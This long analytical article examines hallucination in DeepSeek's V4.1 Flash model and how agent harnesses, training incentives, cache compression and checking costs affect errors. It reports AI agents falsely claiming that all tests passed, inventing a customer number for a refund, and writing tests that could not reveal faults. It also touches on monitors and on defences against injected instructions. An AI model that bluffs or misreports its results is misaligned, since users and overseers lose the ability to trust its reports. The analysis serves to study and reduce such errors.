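MindStudio tested V4.1 Flash in about 79 languages. The model said when it was unsure instead of guessing, and it refused to answer in a language the tester had made up. This is better than its AA-Omniscience score would suggest, perhaps because a made-up language is easier to recognise as unknown than an obscure fact about a real subject. In the same trial, the model got stuck in a loop on a physics problem and solved it on the second attempt.

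Earlier DeepSeek models also had satisfied users. Tabbit reproduced an August Reddit post in which a user had counted at least 100 tool calls by V4 Flash without an error. Gurgui replaced Claude Opus with V4 Pro for a month of real programming work, spent less than $50, and reported in *A Month with DeepSeek* that nothing broke.

None of these accounts concerns the October update, so they can't show whether DeepSeek fixed the loops or the invalid calls.

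Such reports can establish that a fault exists. A single saved session in which the model loops is enough, and it gives DeepSeek something to investigate. But the reports are a poor guide to how often the fault occurs, because people tend to write when something went unusually well or badly. Suppose that 10,000 people each give a model 100 jobs. About 950 of them will see a loop if the model loops on one job in 1,000, and about 100 will if it loops on one in 10,000. Either group is large enough to fill a discussion thread, even though the fault is ten times as common in the first case.

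The favourable reports have the same weakness. Even if the Reddit user's 100 calls were a fair sample, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean one or two faulty calls in a 50-call job. To compare V4.1 Flash with Opus, someone would have to give both models the same jobs in the same harness and publish all the sessions, including the uneventful ones.

### What a harness can catch

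The complaint that a harness cannot cure hallucination covers several different faults. The table lists them separately, along with the errors from Composio's and Kilo's tests.

| What happened | Model | Kind of error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool calls | V4.1 Flash | Malformed output | A check of each call against the tool's description |
| A loop on a physics problem | V4.1 Flash | Looping | A limit on the length of a reply |
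| Hours of "WAIT" and "HOLD ON" | V4 Pro | Looping | A time limit |
| Getting sidetracked | V4 Pro | Poor planning | Usually only a person |
| Problems that the code did not have | V4 Pro | Hallucination | Running the code, for some problems |
| A README with an address that did not work | V4 Flash preview | Hallucination | A request to that address |
| Wrong row numbers | V4 Flash | Hallucination or miscount | A comparison with the spreadsheet |
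| 133 events instead of 148 | V4 Flash | Incomplete reading or miscount | An independent count |

Malformed tool calls are the easiest to deal with. A strict harness checks every call against the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments, and sends faulty calls back to the model before anything runs.

Some of the invalid calls that users complain about may not be the model's fault. V4.1 Flash writes its tool calls in tags that DeepSeek designed, instead of the usual JSON. A harness that doesn't support these tags could reject a correct call or fail to recognise it as a call. An output limit that leaves too little room for the model's reasoning can also make a working model appear to fail.

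A schema check tests only the form of a call. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer, Maria Lopez, but can't find her customer number, so it makes one up. The number has the right length, so the call passes the check, and the refund goes to someone else. A stricter harness could look up the number and compare the names before paying the refund, but a developer would have to anticipate that mistake.

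A harness needs limits to stop loops, and the right limit depends on the kind of loop. In *Deepseek LLM infinite loop on tool usage*, a user of the automation software n8n described how the older DeepSeek V3 often called the same tool repeatedly when the result didn't contain the expected information, until n8n stopped it for taking too many steps. A harness can intervene sooner if it checks whether the same call has produced the same result several times. A step limit doesn't help when the model repeats itself within a single reply, as V4 Pro may have done in the clean-up job, because the step hasn't ended. The harness then needs a limit on time or reply length.

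Stopping a loop leaves the task unfinished. The harness can then retry the task, and the new attempt may succeed, as it did with the physics problem.

Rerunning the tests deals with one kind of false report. If the harness in the delivery-date example runs the tests itself after the last edit and shows the shop owner the results, the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. Some developers also build the tests into the editing tool, so that the model gets the results after every change.

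This works only if the tests cover what matters. In Kilo's trial, V4 Flash wrote tests that called its program's internal functions and never sent a request to the server, so they could not have revealed the wrong address. V4 Pro's tests all passed, but the finished program could not be built. Tests written by someone else, or at least from the specification alone, would have been safer.

The complaint is correct in one sense, because a harness doesn't change the model's weights and so can't remove whatever makes the model produce false statements. But it can supply better information, and it can stop some false statements before they reach the user, as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor did.

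According to GYIBB, the only research direction raised in the Hacker News discussion was Google's CaMeL. That design separates an agent's plan from the untrusted text it reads, so that instructions hidden in a web page or an email can't redirect the agent. It defends against attackers, but a model can still put a false fact into its plan when nobody is attacking it.

Composio's grader caught nearly everything because Composio had set up the data and knew the right answers. A harness in everyday use doesn't have those answers. It can check that the figure 133 appears in a tool result, but the figure will pass even if the result was an incomplete list. A wrong claim about the outside world, such as whether Portugal changes its clocks, will also pass. A developer can require the agent to look up every date rule or tax rate before using it, but has to know beforehand which facts the model is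 likely to get wrong.

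## Whether the cheap design explains the errors

Tom's Hardware wrote that V4.1 Flash's low running costs "come at a price", suggesting that DeepSeek's savings were to blame for the errors. That is possible, since the model is much smaller than DeepSeek's V4 Pro and may store fewer facts. It also keeps a very small KV cache, so it may lose details from a long session. But DeepSeek may instead have trained the model in a way that rewards guessing, which could happen just as easily with an expensive model.

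### What a smaller model loses

The two V4 previews of April are a good test of whether model size affects hallucination, because DeepSeek released them on the same day and V4 Pro had 5.6 times as many parameters as V4 Flash. The extra 1.3 trillion parameters had hardly any effect on how readily the model guessed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 94% for V4 Pro and 96% for V4 Flash.

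V4 Pro got about 53% of all questions wrong, and V4 Flash about 60%. If V4 Pro had guessed as readily as V4 Flash, it would have got about 54% wrong. So roughly 6 of the 7 points between them came from V4 Pro knowing more answers, and only 1 from its slightly lower hallucination rate.

DeepSeek also compared the models before post-training, when they had learned to predict text but not yet to behave as assistants. Their scores at this stage reflect what they have stored more than when they answer or decline. SimpleQA-Verified consists of short factual questions, MultiLoKo tests local knowledge in 31 languages, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions that also require reasoning.

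| Model before post-training | Total parameters | SimpleQA-Verified | MultiLoKo | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | 284 billion | 30.1 | 42.6 | 68.3 |
| V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 42.3 | 45.5 | 74.1 |
| V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 55.2 | 50.9 | 73.5 |

V4.1 Flash matches V4 Pro on the exam questions but gets far fewer obscure facts right. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek described the smaller V4 Flash as "slightly behind" on pure knowledge tasks, but the gap on SimpleQA-Verified was 25 points.

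The number of active parameters, which largely determines how much compute each token takes, seems to matter less for knowledge than the total number. V4.1 Flash uses only 3 billion more active parameters than V4 Flash to generate text and 5 billion fewer to process its input, yet it scores 12 points higher on SimpleQA-Verified. The comparison isn't clean, because V4.1 Flash was also trained on more text and has another 196 billion parameters in Engram, a set of lookup tables that DeepSeek added so that the rest of the network has less to memorise.

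Size therefore gives some support to the strong reading of the headline, because a smaller model knows less and has more occasions to guess. But whether it guesses or declines on those occasions matters more. The table starts from the middle estimate for V4.1 Flash on AA-Omniscience, then substitutes either the knowledge of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon or Carbon's readiness to decline. Carbon's figures come from the slightly newer version of the test.

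| Imagined change to V4.1 Flash | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Carbon's knowledge | 59% | 75% | 31% |
| Carbon's readiness to decline | 40% | 11% | 7% |

The last row is somewhat optimistic, because a model that declines more often also misses some answers it would have got right. Still, the difference is large, and a model doesn't need to be big to decline. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B did so in the same Artificial Analysis test.

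### What training changed

The July update of V4 Flash is the best evidence on training. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's hallucination rate fell to 84% while its accuracy stayed the same. DeepSeek changed neither the number of parameters nor the design of the KV cache, so the new post-training must have caused the drop.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows which part of the post-training made the model guess less. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article on the update, notes that the company didn't explain how the new round differed from the old one. The article also reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 61.8% to 82.7% at the same time, so DeepSeek evidently didn't have to give up agent skills to reduce the guessing.

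A rate of 84% is still very high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), gives an influential explanation of why training leaves so much guessing in place. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek's older V3 model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

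In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can't work out a person's birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model fresh from this stage will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appeared only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, at least about a fifth of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong.

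Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often doesn't because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

They propose to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

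p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering pays if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives:

1. p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0
2. p − pt − t + pt > 0
3. p > t

The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

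| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for an error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The September version of V4.1 Flash gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it must have answered many questions on which its chance was below 50%.

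Most tests have no such threshold. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Two of the nine, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, are also among the 19 results in DeepSeek's launch table for V4.1 Flash. Seventeen of those 19 results are some kind of success rate, so a model gets no credit for admitting that it failed.

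### Whether the guessing argument fits DeepSeek

A benchmark in a launch table influences a model only if the developer trains for that kind of score. DeepSeek's technical report makes it plausible that the company did. DeepSeek built many training tasks whose answers or results a computer could check, and it credits essentially all the gains from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of these tasks and their environments. If the checker rewards a finished task and gives nothing for a truthful "I couldn't do this", training encourages the model to bluff whenever a bluff might pass. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar point about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If they score detailed and confident answers higher, training will produce more such answers whether or not they are true.

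DeepSeek's report doesn't describe how its rewards treat a false claim or an honest admission. The company collected failures that its employees reported and turned them into training tasks. Some of those failures may have been false claims by the model, in which case this training could have reduced them.

Developers everywhere compete on benchmarks of this kind, yet Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe therefore can't explain by itself why one company's models guess so much more than another's. Some developers must also have trained their models to guess less.

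GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reportedly cut its hallucination rate by abstaining more often. Its successor GLM-5.2, which is about half the size of V4 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 28% on AA-Omniscience and answered 25% of the questions correctly. It answered 21% of all questions wrongly, compared with 53% for the V4 Pro preview. V4 Pro answered 43% correctly, but some of that lead may come from lucky guesses on questions where GLM-5.2 abstained. GLM-5.2 looks much worse on a test that counts only right answers, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues criticize.

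Other researchers trace hallucination to different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input, and evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues dispute claims that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a program could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be very limited, but it would never hallucinate. In any case, a limit that applies to every model can't explain why a cheap one would do worse than an expensive one.

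*The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty. If V4.1 Flash does too, DeepSeek could train it to decline more often without teaching it any new facts.

Giving the model a search engine wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and under right-or-wrong grading a guess is still worth more than admitting to not knowing. Their argument therefore applies to agents too, although it applies less to an agent that misreports a result it has just received.

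DeepSeek's efforts to save money did affect the training in one respect. Reasoning uses tokens, so DeepSeek deducted points for long reasoning, with larger deductions at lower effort settings. Users can now choose a low setting to save money, but the model is less accurate there. Its average on eight reasoning-heavy tests falls from 76.3% at the maximum effort of 100 to 67.1% at 25. Hallucination might rise too, since Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more when they couldn't write out their reasoning. But in the legal test, Claude Fable 5.2 invented more at maximum effort than at medium, so the effect of effort on hallucination needs to be measured for each model.

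### How a compressed memory could cause errors

Hallucination rates rose between DeepSeek's V3.2 model and the V4 previews, according to Artificial Analysis. The KV cache shrank at the same time. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4 Pro needed 10% of V3.2's cache memory and V4 Flash needed 7%. AA-Omniscience can't show that the smaller cache caused the rise in hallucinations. Its questions are short, and the answers aren't in the text the model receives, so a wrong date for a treaty, for example, can't be caused by the cache losing that information.

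Compression could matter when the correct information is somewhere in a long history. Each entry in the cache has a key, which helps the model find it, and a value, which holds the content. V4.1 Flash saves space and computation in several ways:

- **Merging.** In the first half of the network, one long-range entry covers two neighbouring tokens.
- **Sharing.** The network has 40 layers, and 38 of them use the long-range history. Only four create entries for it, and the others reuse those.
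- **Rounding.** The model stores the numbers in these entries with 4 bits each. V4 used 8 for most of them.
- **Selection.** For each token it processes, a layer reads at most 512 of the long-range entries, along with separate entries for the latest 128 tokens.

In the delivery-date example, suppose the session has grown to 120,000 tokens and the test results, with their two failures, are somewhere in the middle. In the second half of the network, where each entry covers one token, the 512 selected entries cover about 0.4% of the history. If the selection misses the line about the failures, the model must write its closing message without it. Such messages commonly end with "All tests passed", so the model may write that. This hallucination would contradict a tool result, and in this case the design would have caused it.

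The model has some protection against this. The network makes eight separate selections for each token, so if one group of layers misses a line, another may select it. A missed entry also stays in the cache, where the model may find it when generating the next token. But the model can't recover detail removed by merging and rounding.

DeepSeek's system also uses an approximation when an agent resumes work. The model's short-range entries depend on one another from layer to layer, so rebuilding them exactly would require reprocessing thousands of earlier tokens. The system reprocesses only the last 128, which gives a slightly different result. In the second half of the network, it does this every time the model receives new input, which for an agent means after every tool call.

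However, a smaller cache doesn't necessarily hold less detail about each passage. V4 Flash merged 4 tokens into an entry in some layers and 128 in others, whereas V4.1 Flash never merges more than 2. V4.1 Flash's cache is a quarter the size of V4 Flash's mainly because its layers share entries and each entry takes up less space. Blaming the compression for V4.1 Flash's errors would require explaining why sharing does more harm than the heavy merging it replaced.

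### What the long-context tests show

In April, Zafar warned in *DeepSeek Aims At Memory Shortage With Latest AI Model* that V4's smaller cache might cause "needle in a haystack" failures, in which a model misses a detail in a long text. The article didn't include a test, but some results are now available.

One of them, MRCR, measures almost exactly this: the model has to reproduce a particular passage from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. 4o4-ai's *deepseek v4 a million token context that agents can actually use* reports that with eight similar passages, V4's accuracy stayed above 82% up to 256,000 tokens but was only 59% at a million. V4 does lose track of details in very long texts. But models with ordinary caches also get worse as the text grows, and without an uncompressed V4 for comparison, the result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from compression.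 Most agent sessions are also far shorter than a million tokens.

DeepSeek's technical report for V4.1 Flash has no test of this kind, but it does include results on LongBench-V2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Before post-training, V4.1 Flash scored 45.2, V4 Flash 44.7 and V4 Pro 51.5. V4.1 Flash did no worse than V4 Flash even though its cache was already roughly half the size, which counts against the idea that sharing entries does serious damage. These scores don't reflect the 4-bit storage that cut the cache to a quarter, because DeepSeek introduced that only during post-training. V4 Pro's lead of about 6 points could come from its size, its larger cache or both.

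The finished model, with all its efficiency measures in place, scored slightly higher than V4 Pro 0813 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the long-document test AA-LCR. DeepSeek also found that allowing the model up to a million tokens of history during training improved its results on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. The model would have gained little from the longer history if it couldn't use the older parts.

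The best evidence would be an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. DeepSeek must have run several, because it describes the loss from 4-bit storage as "marginal" and the loss from the approximate rebuilding as "negligible". It doesn't give the scores, so readers can't tell whether the tests included long agent sessions or counted false statements. DeepSeek kept 8-bit storage for the short-range entries because they were sensitive to rounding, which suggests that it checked for damage and avoided some of it.

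DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that errors in selecting and rebuilding cache entries may still harm the model in situations the company hasn't tested, and it promises more tests of both. The small cache could plausibly make V4.1 Flash hallucinate, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does. By contrast, the July update shows that training changed how often a DeepSeek model guessed.

### Experiments that could decide

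Anyone with access to the model could begin with a simple test that compares its closing reports on three versions of a 200,000-token coding session. In the first version, the result "2 tests failed" appears 1,000 tokens before the end. In the second, it appears 190,000 tokens before the end. In the third, the tests never ran.

| What the model does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reports the failures when they are recent, but claims success when they are far back | It loses the result in the long history |
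| Claims success even when the failures are recent | Training, or a careless reading of the record |
| Claims success when the tests never ran | Training, since there was no result to lose |

The tester should also ask the model directly how many tests failed. If it gives the right number after reporting that everything passed, it had access to the result and the cache isn't at fault.

Even if the model failed only on text far back in its context, that would not prove that compression caused the failure, because other models have trouble with long texts too. To find out, someone would have to run the same weights with a different cache, for example one with 8-bit storage, more than 512 entries per layer or an exact rebuilding of the short-range entries. Researchers outside DeepSeek can try this because the weights are public. But DeepSeek trained the model to work with the compressed cache,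 so the model may not benefit from a better one. Settling the question would require training two copies that differ only in the cache, which is expensive.

Training is easier to isolate. DeepSeek changed only the weights in the October update, and both versions remain available to download. If the two versions make false reports at different rates on the same sessions in the same harness, the cache design can't be the reason for the difference. DeepSeek hasn't published this comparison.

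A tester would need about 430 sessions per model to reliably distinguish a model that makes a false report in 5% of sessions from one that does so in 10%. At that sample size, the distance test would require about 1,300 requests of 200,000 tokens each. The input would cost about $40 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

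## What errors cost over a long task

Even a low error rate per step can ruin a long task. Suppose each step (one call to the model and whatever the harness does in response) succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that all n steps succeed is then s^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 61% chance of completing a 50-step task without an error (0.99^50). At 98%, the chance falls to about 36%.

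| Steps that go right | 10-step job | 50-step job | 200-step job | Length at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

Halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles the length of the job it can manage. A model that invents something in 1% of its steps and one that does so in 2% would look much the same in a short trial, but the difference would show over a day's work.

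### Why errors do not simply multiply

The formula underestimates how often agents that correct themselves succeed. An agent that breaks the delivery-date program may see a test fail and repair the line. If an agent that gets 98% of its steps right also fixes half of its errors before they do harm, its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. If it fixes four in five, the chance is 82%. But the agent needs some sign that it made a mistake, and a hallucination may not produce one. An agent that wrongly believes Portugal doesn't change its clocks may write a test that expects the wrong dates, and the test will pass.

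The formula gives overly optimistic results because it treats each step as independent of earlier ones. Because of that one false belief, the agent may change the help page, correct "wrong" dates in old orders and tell the owner that the problem is solved. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect called self-conditioning, in which earlier errors in the history make later ones more likely. A manual review of failed agent runs found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These shares are rough because people can disagree about whether a step was correct.

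If one error leads to others, errors will cluster in a few runs. At a 1% error rate, 100 runs of 50 steps contain about 50 errors. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 40 of the runs. If every first error led to four more, the same 50 errors would affect only about 10 runs, but each of those would contain five. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that assuming independent errors is a useful baseline but that nobody has confirmed it as a law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

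Agents also often fail to keep an accurate record of the requirements, the finished work and the facts they have found, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). A harness that shortens the history to save space can make this worse. *The Horizon Gap* warns that it may drop a safety rule given at the start of the session because the rule has not come up since.

*LongHorizon-Harness* proposes an independent audit each time the state of the task changes. Early checks can save a lot of work. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would need about 61 steps on average to finish a 50-step job if a perfect check followed every ten steps, because it would repeat only the ten-step blocks that contained an error. With a single check at the end, it would need about 137.

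### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index from the tokens each model reads and writes. The table gives costs on version 4.3.2, with every model at maximum effort. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and the Anthropic figure from its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
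|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 45 | $0.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $5.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which DeepSeek chose for its launch comparison, costs almost eight times as much per task as V4.1 Flash 1017. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released less than three weeks after that launch, costs less than three times as much. The figure of 26 cents per task for V4.1 Flash 1017 is based on DeepSeek's peak prices, and it would be about 13 cents off-peak.

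Long outputs offset part of DeepSeek's price advantage. V4.1 Flash 1017 wrote 210 million tokens over the whole index, compared with 60 million for GPT-6 Astra and a median of 140 million for large open-weight models. Astra's output costs about 42 times as much per token as DeepSeek's at peak rates, but only about 12.5 times as much per task, largely because DeepSeek's model writes 3.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek's model also writes about four times as fast as Astra, so the extra length needn't make it slower.

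Anthropic's models show the same effect. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by three quarters. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as much as Fable 5. Running it one effort level below the maximum saved $1.04 per task and lowered its score by only one point.

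Tasks cost more on version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis reported costs per task of $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5, $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, or 1.7 to 1.9 times their earlier costs. If V4.1 Flash 1017's cost rose in proportion, it would be between 44 and 50 cents. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer, costs $26.54 per task, more than 50 times that estimate. But GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost, a little under a dollar. Switching from GPT-6.2 Sol to V4.1 Flash 1017 would save a company perhaps 50 cents per task, but V4.1 Flash 1017 scores 25 points lower.

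### Checking results and rerunning failures

These costs are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A user who needs a correct result also has to check the work and rerun the failures. Let c be the cost of a run, v the cost of a check, p the chance that a run is correct, and d the share of wrong runs that the check catches. Assume that the check never rejects a correct result and that every rerun has the same chance of success.

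1. The check accepts all the right results, which make up a share p of the runs.
2. It also accepts the wrong results that it misses, a share (1 − p)(1 − d).
3. The chance that it accepts a run is therefore a = p + (1 − p)(1 − d).
4. Getting one accepted result takes 1 ÷ a runs on average, so it costs (c + v) ÷ a.
5. The share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − p)(1 − d) ÷ a.

Suppose the check catches 80% of wrong results. A cheap model costs $0.26 per run and is right 70% of the time, while an expensive one costs $3 and is right 90% of the time. The run costs are close to those measured for V4.1 Flash 1017 and GPT-6 Astra, but the other numbers are invented. The check accepts 76% of the cheap model's runs and 92% of the expensive model's.

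| Cost of a check | Cheap model, cost per accepted result | Dear model, cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.47 | $3.37 |
| $5 | $6.92 | $8.70 |
| $20 | $26.66 | $25.00 |

An automatic test might cost ten cents or less. At $60 an hour, a five-minute check by a person costs $5 and a twenty-minute check costs $20. The cheap model loses its advantage once a check costs more than about $12.76, because it needs more runs per accepted result and each run needs a check.

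The price of the alternative matters too. If GPT-6.1 Sol, at 72 cents, were also right 90% of the time, the cheap model would be the better buy only when a check cost less than about $1.93, which is about two minutes of that person's time.

Reruns can also work much worse than the formula suggests. Suppose the cheap model always fails on the same 30% of tasks. Rerunning those tasks never produces a right answer, so the user keeps paying until the check misses a wrong one, which takes five runs on average. With $5 checks, the average cost per accepted result rises to $11.57, and 30% of those results are wrong. If the expensive model always failed on the same 10% of tasks, it would cost $11.20 per accepted result, and 10% of those results would be wrong. This is a good reason to limit the number of times a failed job is rerun.

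### Errors that pass the check

When the check catches an error, the user pays for another run and another check, about $5 in the middle row of the table. A missed error can cost far more because the user acts on it. For example, the refund goes to the wrong customer, or the buyer of the bakeries goes ahead without the landlord's consent.

Under the original assumptions, 79 of every 1,000 results accepted from the cheap model are wrong, compared with 22 from the expensive model. If each check costs $5, the cheap model saves about $1,775 per 1,000 accepted results, but that saving disappears if an undetected error does more than about $31 of damage on average. An error may do less damage than that in a draft that someone will rewrite anyway, but probably not in a tax return.

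The cost per accepted result can be misleading because it falls when the check misses more errors. If the check caught nothing, the cheap model's results would cost $5.26 each, but 30% of them would be wrong. If it caught 95% of errors for the same $5, each result would cost $7.36 and only 2.1% would be wrong. Those results would be about as reliable as the expensive model's with the weaker check, and $1.34 cheaper each. A developer who has already chosen a cheap model may therefore gain more from improving the check than from changing the model.

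An agent that reports its failures also saves money, because the user can skip the check on those runs. Suppose the cheap agent still fails 30 times in 100 but reports 20 of those failures, and the check catches 8 of the other 10. The cost per accepted result then falls from $6.92 to $5.92, and the share of accepted results that are wrong falls from 7.9% to 2.8%.

A checker who relies on the agent's own report may catch much less than 80% of errors. If the agent writes that all 40 tests passed, a hurried reviewer may not run them again. A harness's automatic checks take little effort, but they miss errors that nobody anticipated.

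### Dividing work between cheap and strong models

Many developers use more than one model. In its *First Take* on V4 Flash, the research firm Gartner recommended using V4 Flash for most of the work and passing a task to a flagship model when V4 Flash reaches a set number of retries or gets stuck on an unusually hard problem. Gartner put V4 Flash's cost at roughly a tenth of a traditional flagship's.

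The assumed values from the example give an estimate of what such a rule would achieve. Here the cheap model attempts each task once, and the expensive model takes over if the result fails the check. Each check costs $5.

| Strategy | Cost per accepted result | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | $6.92 | 7.9% |
| Cheap model once, then the dear one | $7.35 | 6.5% |
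| Dear model only | $8.70 | 2.2% |

The mixed strategy costs less than the expensive model but leaves almost as many wrong results as the cheap one. A task moves to the expensive model only when the check rejects the result. The harmful errors are those the check accepts, such as a false success that the agent reports confidently, so these tasks never reach the retry limit.

The rule works much better when the cheap model keeps failing on the same tasks. If it always fails on the same 30%, handing a task to the expensive model after one rejected attempt still costs $7.35 and leaves 6.5% wrong, compared with $11.57 and 30% for endless reruns. This assumes that the expensive model gets 90% of those tasks right, which is optimistic, since tasks that one model fails are often hard for others.

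To reduce undetected errors, a developer has to decide before the work starts which tasks need the stronger model. How hard a task's result is to check matters at least as much as how hard the task is. Converting a thousand files to a new format may suit the cheaper model even if it fails often, because a program can verify every file. A short summary of a contract may be easy to write, but someone has to read the contract to check it.

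There are few measured results for this kind of division. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that included a stronger model cut fabrication by more than a third, but the stronger model only supervised the work. Seibert Group gave V4 Flash and Claude different jobs during its day with the two models, so the results can't show what the company would have saved or lost by using one model for both.

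Some software divides the work even more finely. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* describes Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that sends each step of an agent's work to whichever model best suits its needs for speed, quality or cost. Switching models mid-task costs extra, however, because one model can't use another's KV cache, so the new model has to read the whole history at the full input rate. For a history of 120,000 tokens, that would cost about 96 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly four times the average cost of a task with V4.1 Flash 1017 in version 4.3.2 of the index.

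The harness can avoid most of that expense by giving the stronger model a short summary instead of the full history. But if the cheap model writes the summary, it may include false claims, and the stronger model won't have the tool results that contradict them.
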